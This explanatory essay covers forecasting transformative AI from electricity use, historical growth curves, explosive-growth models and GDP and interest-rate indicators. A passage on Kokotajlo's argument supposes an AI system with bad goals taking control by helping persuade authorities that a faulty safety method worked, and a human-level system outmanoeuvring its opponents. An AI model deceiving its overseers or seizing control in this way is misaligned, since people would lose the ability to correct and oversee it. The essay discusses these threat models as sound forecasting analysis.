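Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). That was twice the 2018 figure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres' electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The table's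 2025 total and 2030 projection are also IEA figures, taken from Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

| Year | All data centres (TWh) | Average yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 | – |
| 2018 | 205 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 415 | 12.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | 17% |
| 2030 (projection) | 950 | 14% |

The rows up to 2018 come from different researchers than the later ones, so the growth rate between 2018 and 2024 is approximate.

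Efficiency has kept improving, but the amount of computing has grown much faster than it did in the 2010s. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI chips have been getting about 1.3 times as efficient each year. That is slightly faster than in the 2010s, when energy per virtual machine fell 20 percent a year, a 1.25-fold improvement in efficiency. If AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 and their efficiency improved 1.3-fold, they did almost twice as much computing as in 2024. In the 2010s, the number of virtual machines grew by only about 26 percent a year.

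Some of the earlier savings will also be hard to repeat. PUE can't fall below 1, so a data centre that has reached 1.2 can cut its electricity use by at most another 17 percent by lowering its PUE. Koomey's *MIT processor database just released* (2026) presents data through 2025 showing that the number of transistors on a chip is growing more slowly than under Moore's law, by which it doubles every two years. The data cover general-purpose processors, however, and AI mostly runs on other chips.

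*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that AI alone used tens of gigawatts (GW) of power worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. AI data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If that continues, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, close to the 120 GW that all US industry used on average in 2025.

Ostrovsky's extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection. Data centres totalling 100 GW and running at 70 percent of capacity would use about 610 TWh a year, nearly two-thirds of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The IEA expects demand from AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year. Forecasters who agree about present electricity use can therefore still disagree widely about the next four years.

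Electricity use has grown fast, but the most dramatic forecasts were far too high. Tanner and colleagues describe as outliers the predictions that AI would use as much as 20 percent of the world's energy by 2025. If the forecasters meant electricity, that would have been about 6,500 TWh, or 13 times what data centres of all kinds used that year. If they meant primary energy, the gap was about 30-fold. Another estimate put data centre use at nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026, which would require it to more than double in one year. On the Metaculus question *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more*, 94 forecasters gave an 86 percent chance that AI would not use a tenth of the world's electricity before 2031.

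### Modelling demand and efficiency together

Kim and colleagues studied the possible effects of growth in AI computing and gains in efficiency up to 2050. They added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates the links between the economy, energy supply and emissions, and ran it for the United States. The model multiplies the number of operations that AI systems perform by the energy needed per operation. That energy includes cooling, storage and other overheads. These matter a great deal if, as Ostrovsky estimates, chips account for less than half of an AI data centre's power use.

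The number of operations depends on incomes and prices. In the baseline, a 1 percent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by about 2.5 percent (an income elasticity of 2.5), and energy per operation stays constant. US AI data centres then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10 percent of the country's electricity.

Kim and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time. Making demand more or less sensitive to price altered electricity use by no more than 5 percent. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increased it by about 150 percent by mid-century. Faster efficiency gains reduced it substantially, and in the rapid-gains scenario, demand outweighed efficiency only if the income elasticity was very high. If gains were slow or levelled off, demand outweighed efficiency sooner. So whether electricity use follows AI output depends on how fast efficiency improves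 and for how long.

The model's figures are less convincing than its mechanism. Since energy per operation is constant in the baseline, electricity use and computing must grow at the same rate, and both only double between 2030 and 2050. That is about 3.5 percent a year, although AI's power needs have recently doubled every year. In the rapid scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, only a little faster than AI chips have been improving. Yet this reduces electricity demand so much that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. The most likely explanation is that the model's demand for AI grows too slowly.

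### Electricity for half of the world's work

AI that did half of the world's work would be transformative by most definitions. One can estimate how much electricity it would need from the number of tokens it would process. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- AI needs about 12 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day.
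- A million tokens cost $1.40 on average.
- Running the models takes 60 percent of that revenue.
- Electricity makes up 12 percent of the running costs.
- A kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents.

The electricity needed for one day of human work is then

12 × 1.40 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 20 kilowatt-hours.

Half the work of four billion people who each work 250 days a year would take about 10,000 TWh a year, an average of 1,100 GW. That is almost a third of the electricity the world uses now and about 20 times what all data centres used in 2025. With Barnett's lower figure of about three billion workers, it would take 7,500 TWh.

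The number of tokens needed for a day's work is the weakest assumption. Analysts who used AI for tasks such as building financial models needed roughly 7 to 30 million, but these tasks are easy to divide up and check. If harder work took 100 million tokens a day, the total would exceed 80,000 TWh, more than twice the world's present electricity use. Before such data were available, a guess of 140 million tokens at $5 per million seemed reasonable, and would have made the estimate about 40 times larger. Inferring electricity use from prices adds another source of error, because a company can cut its prices without using less electricity.

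Even so, if the central estimate is right, total energy use could fail to reveal transformative AI. Generating 10,000 TWh in fossil-fuelled power stations would take about 25,000 TWh of primary energy, 14 percent of what the world used in 2022. AI could therefore take over half of the world's work in a single year without meeting Barnett's 130 percent test, unless it also set off a boom in factories and robots.

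### Deployment and construction

Electricity use is good evidence of how much computing equipment is running, because operators have to pay for the power regardless of what people believe about AI. Construction gives earlier evidence, because announced projects give forecasters a year or two's notice of new computing capacity. For example, Ostrovsky reports that the first phase of a new Meta data centre, with a capacity of 1.7 GW, should open by early 2028. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres, and the IEA expects their spending to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that their spending already exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

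But plans can also mislead. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts of demand. If they are right, an exaggerated forecast has had economic consequences, as one did in 1999.

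Electricity figures also vary widely by location. Data centres use about 20 percent of metered electricity in Ireland and 25 percent in Virginia, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, but about 1.5 percent worldwide. Koomey found that only one of four large utility areas in Ohio had seen significant growth in recent years. Companies disclose little about how much of their electricity goes to AI, and they measure it in different ways, so estimates for AI alone are less certain than those for data centres as a whole.

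None of these figures measures what the AI can do. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query in 2024 and newer measurements of 0.24 to 0.3 watt-hours for a typical text query. The methods differ, but if the drop is real, a data centre could answer about ten times as many queries with the same electricity. Its operator could also switch to a far more capable model without using more power.

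## Dating the future from growth curves of population and world output

A forecaster who tracks energy or electricity has to choose a threshold, such as a 30 percent jump. Some growth curves seem to give a date without a threshold, because they become infinite in a particular year. In 1960, three researchers in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department fitted such a curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population on that day was about 8.3 billion. Later researchers fitted similar curves to gross world product (GWP). These curves interest AI forecasters because AI is the most plausible cause of the economic explosion the curves predict.

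### The population forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The formula that fitted them best was

*N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>*,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The part in brackets is the time left until population becomes infinite, and 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The 24 estimates typically differed from the formula by only about 7 percent.

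This curve is a hyperbola with an exponent so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time left. Population therefore doubles whenever the time left halves. With 80 years to go, the next doubling takes 40 years, the one after that 20, then 10, then 5. These intervals never total more than 80 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. If one doubling takes 40 years, ten take 400 years, and population is still finite at any date one cares to name. The two kinds of growth differ in what sets the growth rate:

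- Exponential: *growth rate = constant*
- Hyperbolic: *growth rate = constant × population* (when the exponent is 1)

Von Foerster and colleagues expected the growth rate to rise with population because people can communicate and form coalitions, which might help a larger population deal with its environment and grow faster. Animals in a crowded habitat, by contrast, compete for food, which slows their population growth.

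The table compares the formula with population figures from IDN's *UN Projects World Population to Rise from 8.2 to 10.3 Billion* and, for 2025, Statistics Times' *World Population* (2025).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula's figure for 2025 is for the start of the year. By the middle of the year, it had already reached 131 billion.

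Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994 and fell behind it later in the 1990s. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's earlier. Statistics Times puts peak population growth at 2.28 percent a year, in 1963. By 1984, the formula required 2.3 percent, and actual growth was slowing. The total took another decade to fall behind because population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change at least ten years late.

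Population left the curve because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. For most of history, better technology had mainly led to more people, and living standards changed little. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat," to bring the average family down to just over two children, but family size fell toward that level without a world authority to set it.

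The forecast was partly a joke. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never expected a doomsday and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population in check. *Doomsday* also ran the curve backwards and found that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The case is still a useful warning. The formula fitted almost 2,000 years of data but failed within 40 years of publication because a relationship that nobody had needed to question stopped holding.

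### World output and the year 2047

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product (GWP) because he thought output was a better indicator than population of people's capacity to innovate. His main data series begins in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which assumes that 4 million people each lived on $400 a year. By 2019, GWP was $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the older figures are largely population estimates converted into dollars.

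Leaving out chance events, Roodman's model is

*growth rate = s × GWP<sup>B</sup>*,

where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is anything above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman made the model stochastic, so that random shocks alter growth at every moment and have lasting effects. For example, a plague that reduces output also slows later growth, because the growth rate depends on output. He estimated the model's constants from the historical data and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

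When the equation was run from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. When it was run from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. These figures allow for random events and uncertainty about the equation's constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

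Roodman fitted his growth model to the data up to one date, used it to predict gross world product at the next, and repeated this for 14 dates. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model predicts. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted.

Accounting for this slowdown delays the forecast date by decades. Even with data up to 2019, the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, although GWP had grown by about 3.5 percent a year over the previous two decades. The original model's median date for growth of 30 percent a year is 2043. Forcing the model to start from 3.5 percent moves that date to about 2075, and starting from 2 percent, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries, moves it to 2110 or later. The 2043 date therefore depends heavily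 on an acceleration that the model predicted but that had not happened by 2019.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, since the time inventions take to spread would be enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources to a related model and let the economy deplete them, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it looks, and that output might one day rise or fall dramatically. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median year. He presents it as an "outside view," based on historical patterns, to set against the reasonable expectation that growth will slow to 2.5 percent a year or less.

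### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explained the same long acceleration without a curve that becomes infinite. He described history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. The table shows his preferred version.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it began to dominate |
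|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model dates industry so late because it treats the industrial revolution as a long, gradual transition. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model implied that the doubling time would shorten. Instead, by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

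Hanson's model fitted the historical data with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his model also had more adjustable constants, which makes a close fit easier. He then fitted his models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise, while a simpler sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise.

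If another growth mode follows and speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, world output will double about every one to two weeks. If each new mode raises output by a similar factor, Hanson calculates that the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If each mode instead goes through a similar number of its own doublings, the next arrives in about 2067 or 2075. Neither the speed nor the date deserves much confidence, because there have been only two past transitions between human economies. But Hanson's model shows that one can reject the hyperbola and still expect a dramatic acceleration.

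### More output, more minds, more ideas

Economists have a theory of why growth might accelerate. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the idea of a plough. A larger population has more ideas, which raise output for everyone, and the extra output feeds a still larger population.

Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input grows from two units to six over the next generation. Because all the inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

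The loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. Output has kept growing, but extra output no longer produces extra people to have ideas. AI could restore the loop if it could do the work of people, including research, because companies can use output to build more computers and run more AI workers on them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this would lead to hyperbolic growth. Once AI can replace workers, labour becomes a kind of capital, and output depends only on capital (*K*) and technology (*A*):

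*output = A × K<sup>β</sup>*

Here *β* measures how much output rises when capital grows and technology stays the same. Technology improves with spending on research, but ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy that implies technology eventually rises by about 25 percent when research spending doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Growth is hyperbolic if

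*β + 0.32 > 1*,

that is, if *β* is above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling capital raises output by 60 percent, and doubling research adds 25 percent on top of that. Together they double output, which is enough for exponential growth. If *β* is 1, so that twice as many factories and AI workers make twice as much, output rises about 2.5-fold and each round of growth is faster than the last.

Growth could also be explosive without any technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equivalent to a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year by building AI workers and equipment for them. This assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

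Critics say the result is built into the equations. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in models where output depends only on capital, growth eventually slows if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. This objection is stronger against the calculation without technological progress than against the one with it, which works for any *β* above 0.68. Even without technological progress, growth can take a long time to slow. Suppose the exponent is 0.95 and capital initially grows by 50 percent a year. After a thousandfold increase, capital will still be growing by about 35 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear.

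Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If some essential tasks resist automation, they limit the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. Land and energy may be hard to expand quickly, and governments may restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. They report that the Open Philanthropy study of explosive growth had tentatively given such growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

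The 2047 date from Roodman's curve is not a forecast of when AI will arrive. The curve extends a history in which more output led to more people, which has not been true for over a century. The theory explains what might happen once AI can replace workers, but forecasting when that will be possible requires other evidence, such as progress in AI.

### How good are the old data?

The idea that growth accelerated steadily for thousands of years also depends on figures for periods when hardly anyone counted people. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the sources of the population figures in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate rose in proportion to population. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE apparently come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

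Garfinkel also doubted that the data, even if accepted, show steady acceleration. He estimated the equivalent of Roodman's *B* from population figures up to 1700. The plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with exponential growth. He thought a single shift in the centuries around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration did. Farming societies differed from industrial ones in their energy sources, education, institutions and attitudes to progress, so one equation might not describe both.

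The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very unreliable. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise. That is much more plausible, so most of the evidence for an early acceleration disappears.

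Christiano preferred a model of continuous, noisy acceleration because a model with several separate growth modes has more constants to adjust, and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition between growth modes lasting several centuries would look much like continuous acceleration. He added that even the later data are guesswork for much of the world, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost.

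Roodman objected in reply that Garfinkel's paper mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer had found, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. This is a fair criticism of the paper's framing, but Garfinkel's range for *B* before 1700 also includes zero. Roodman also wanted critics to state an explicit statistical model, because without one nobody can say how much better one story fits than another. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

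Garfinkel makes a strong case against a precise curve but a weaker one against future acceleration, because one-off shifts have happened before and AI could cause another. Christiano took roughly this view, arguing that history can't show that a growth explosion is coming soon but does undermine the assumption that the future must resemble the past few decades.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus checks several economic series for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defines as the time when economic growth exceeds 20 percent a year. He asks whether the economy can easily replace labour and other slow-growing inputs with information capital, such as computers and software. If it can, production shifts toward the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If it can't, better computers matter less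 and less, because the economy still needs people and materials.

In one simulation, information technology improves by 10 percent a year and can replace labour fairly easily. Growth looks ordinary for about 70 years and then rises sharply. Wages also soar, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this theory and applied them to US data.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
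|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1) | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100 percent | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Negative: the ratio fell slowly after 1960 |
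| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100 percent | Positive, but the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen |
| Hidden progress | Productivity surges in industries that use information technology | Negative: no broad surge |

The test for hidden progress is a response to the claim that statistics miss most of the benefit of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than official figures show, the industries that use them should appear unusually productive.

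Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. Growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Using several series makes the evidence stronger. Productivity growth could speed up for reasons unrelated to computers, but those reasons would be less convincing if capital's share of income and information capital rose at the same time. The extrapolated dates are much weaker evidence, because they extend recent trends in a straight line, while the theory predicts a sudden change. As Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate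 of innovation never changes. The tests therefore suit a slow takeover by steadily improving machines. If AI became able to do most jobs within a few years, these series would probably start to move only once companies had put it to use.

Nordhaus's data end in 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's more recent tracker also showed no decisive evidence of transformation by July 2026. If the lab is right that the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall, the slow fall that Nordhaus counted against a singularity is weaker evidence than it seemed.

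## GDP growth as the sign that transformative AI has arrived

GDP growth can serve as a sign that transformative AI has arrived, although growth curves are a doubtful way to predict when it will. If AI took over most of the world's work, output should grow far faster than its usual 3 percent or so a year. The test works only if growth speeds up soon after transformative AI arrives and statisticians can measure the increase.

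### Doubling times and growth thresholds

Christiano used gross world product (GWP) to describe the speed of AI takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that dominates events. In a slow takeoff, GWP doubles over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. GWP now takes about 20 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be unmistakable, and people would have some time to react before growth became faster still.

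Other forecasters choose a growth rate for a single year. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses 30 percent, as Barnett did, and some surveys use 15 percent. The table shows how long output would take to double if each rate lasted.

| Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 |
| 15% | 5 |
| 19% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1 |

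Defining advanced AI by GDP growth rather than by its abilities can change a forecast more than any evidence about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks (the XPT) for experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median answers to a survey that followed.

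| Group | AGI by 2070 | A year of growth above 15% by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 13% | 3.8% |
| All experts (58–59) | 25% | 16% |
| AI experts (23) | 20% | 15% |

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. It called the growth condition "transformative AI". The superforecasters thought AGI was more than three times as likely as a single year of 15 percent growth. Some may have expected AGI shortly before 2070 and faster growth afterwards, but that can't explain much of the difference. In the tournament itself, superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and a 2.75 percent chance of 15 percent growth in any year by then. Someone who saw only the growth forecast would conclude that they hardly expected advanced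 AI this century.

The exact ratios deserve little weight. In the survey, the superforecasters' median for 15 percent growth by 2100 was 3 percent, lower than their median for the same event by 2070, even though a later deadline cannot make the event less likely. The survey did not reward accuracy, and they answered it around the time ChatGPT came out. The gap between the probabilities of AGI and explosive growth also conflicts with much of growth theory. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economists' models and found that AI able to replace labour typically speeds up growth, and that AI able to do research speeds it up further. A forecaster who trusted those models would give the two events fairly similar probabilities.

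### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that growth could stay normal until it was too late to act. He cares most about the point of no return. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but perhaps of different abilities and after different delays:

- *growth accelerates = date AI can speed up the economy + time to deploy it*
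- *point of no return = date AI can take control, or help people take it + time to do so*

GDP growth may not accelerate at the same time as transformative AI arrives, so anyone who wants to use growth as a warning needs a reason to think the two dates will be close. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

He gives several reasons why control could be lost before economic growth speeds up. AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace workers throughout the economy, but one system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and robots, which take time to build, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI system with bad goals might gain control without conquest if its developers had used a faulty safety method.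 It would only need to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, which many respected people would already believe. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret, so the economy would never benefit from it.

Kokotajlo presents these as possibilities, and accepts that the point of no return could instead coincide with faster growth or come years after it. His argument refutes the claim that TAI must be at least five years away because AI has not yet raised growth. It is weaker support for expecting no economic warning at all, since developers would probably sell less capable systems for years beforehand. Those sales could make AI companies very valuable without changing world output. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that the companies' share prices would be a much better metric than GWP, though still not a great one.

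Kokotajlo also objects to Christiano's use of gross world product (GWP) to measure takeoff speed. He considers a takeoff slow if people get warnings before the point of no return, with small failures coming before large ones, many different projects building AI, and the risks widely known. He describes two futures in which Christiano's criterion gives the opposite answer.

In one scenario, companies take years to deploy new technology. By the time anyone builds an AI system that could take control, weaker systems have made fortunes, smaller accidents have happened and everyone is worried. The dangerous system needs little time to neutralise its opponents. Research then speeds up so much that GDP growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of growth near 30 percent. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though people had plenty of warning.

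In the other scenario, a government and a technology company requisition the country's main computing centres and build a human-level system with little warning. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million for a normal working year, so few employers would want it. But it can outmanoeuvre its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. High costs and other bottlenecks then hold the economy back, so GWP doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, which makes this a slow takeoff by the criterion.

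### Europe before 1700

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution began only around 1760, and on his reading, world output did not grow much faster until about 1850. People elsewhere had therefore lost much of their ability to prevent European dominance while world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend.

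A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, and gave population figures that imply these yearly growth rates:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast for its time. If population had grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have risen about 4,000-fold, far more than anyone thinks it did. Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown at similar rates in several earlier centuries, so an observer would have had no good reason to suspect a new era until about 1700, when it was too late. The commenter argued that if US output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, nobody would be surprised by the end of the second doubling to hear that something had changed.

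Kokotajlo concluded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than gross world product, because growth would probably accelerate there first. The British figures fit this, since growth there nearly tripled after 1500 while the world rate only doubled. But the estimates are rough and measure population rather than output. Even if they are right, they show only that a careful observer of the right country might have noticed in time.

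### When output explodes and prices collapse

GDP growth could also fail as a sign because of how statisticians calculate it. To add up different goods, such as apples and computers, they weight each good by its price, and prices usually fall fastest for the goods whose output grows fastest.

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, each at $1 a unit. The next year, a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people use 15 units of it. The price and quantity of apples stay the same. It is correct to say either that output triples, from $6 to $18 at the old prices, or that it grows 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50 at the new prices.

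Many countries now use chain-weighting, which updates the prices every year. The US method takes the geometric mean of the two answers, which gives growth of 102 percent in this example. But the problem returns if the revolution continues. Suppose that every year brass output rises fivefold and its price falls by 90 percent, while the output and price of apples stay the same.

| Year | Brass output (units) | Brass price | Brass share of spending | Measured growth |
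|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 15 | $0.10 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | $0.01 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | $0.001 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 1,875 | $0.0001 | 6% | 23% |
| 5 | 9,375 | $0.00001 | 3% | 13% |

By the fifth year, measured growth is below the 15 percent threshold, although the brass industry is expanding as fast as ever. If the industry were computing instead of brass, someone who looked only at that year's growth would see a healthy economy and no revolution, even though growth in the earlier years had been enormous. Chain-weighted GDP therefore does reflect a sudden change in a large industry, but the effect would be much smaller if brass had started at 1 percent of spending, as a new technology usually does.

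One commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* defended how statisticians calculate real GDP. The commenter argued that if people value the thousandth unit of brass very little, its growth should count for little, and that over short periods real GDP measures roughly how much better off people are. This is a good defence of GDP as a measure of welfare, but Wentworth replied that his main conclusions don't depend on treating it as one. Forecasters want to know how far technology has advanced, and a smooth GDP curve is poor evidence that it advanced smoothly.

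A deeper problem is that new goods can lower measured growth while making people better off, as Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before, plus music. But GDP growth is an average weighted by spending, so once people spend half their money on music, measured growth falls to 3 percent. As food becomes abundant, they spend ever more of their income on music, and growth approaches 1 percent.

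AI could invent new goods very quickly, so Trammell thinks an explosion in prosperity might leave GDP growth almost unchanged. He still takes explosive growth seriously, because robots that can build robots might multiply extremely fast, as some animals do (an octopus can have around 250,000 offspring in a year). But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, will hold growth to no more than ten times its present rate. When he also allows for the possibility that a fully automated economy grows slowly, he puts even odds on growth never exceeding that rate, which is about 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for TAI.

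GDP also covers only production that ultimately serves people. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Open Philanthropy's study of explosive growth, the economist Korinek imagines humans and AI systems on separate islands. The humans sell oil and buy AI services, which are wonderful but make up a small part of what they consume. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year. The humans' GDP rises modestly, and might fall if the AI systems' demand made energy expensive. Korinek considered an AI takeoff with a fairly stagnant human economy one of the central scenarios.

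Current GDP accounting would capture part of such a takeoff, because a new data centre counts as investment. But the electricity and maintenance that AI systems use are intermediate inputs, which are not counted in GDP unless they lead to something that people buy or invest in. Barnett added his energy condition for cases like this.

### Interest rates as an early warning

If investors expect faster growth, they should change how much they save now, and interest rates should move years before output does. Chow and colleagues therefore propose watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

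Consider someone who can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year. An extra dollar is worth less to a person who is already rich. If consumption grows by *g* percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about *θg* percent, where *θ* measures how quickly people tire of additional spending. People also prefer to have things sooner, partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. Call that discount *ρ*. The loan is worth making only if the interest makes up for both:

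*r = ρ + θg*

With *ρ* at 1 percent, *θ* at 1 and consumption per person growing at 1 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 percent. If people expect growth of 30 percent, the rate is 1 + 1 × 30 = 31 percent. People who expect to become that much richer would not lend at 2 percent, because the repayment would hardly matter to them.

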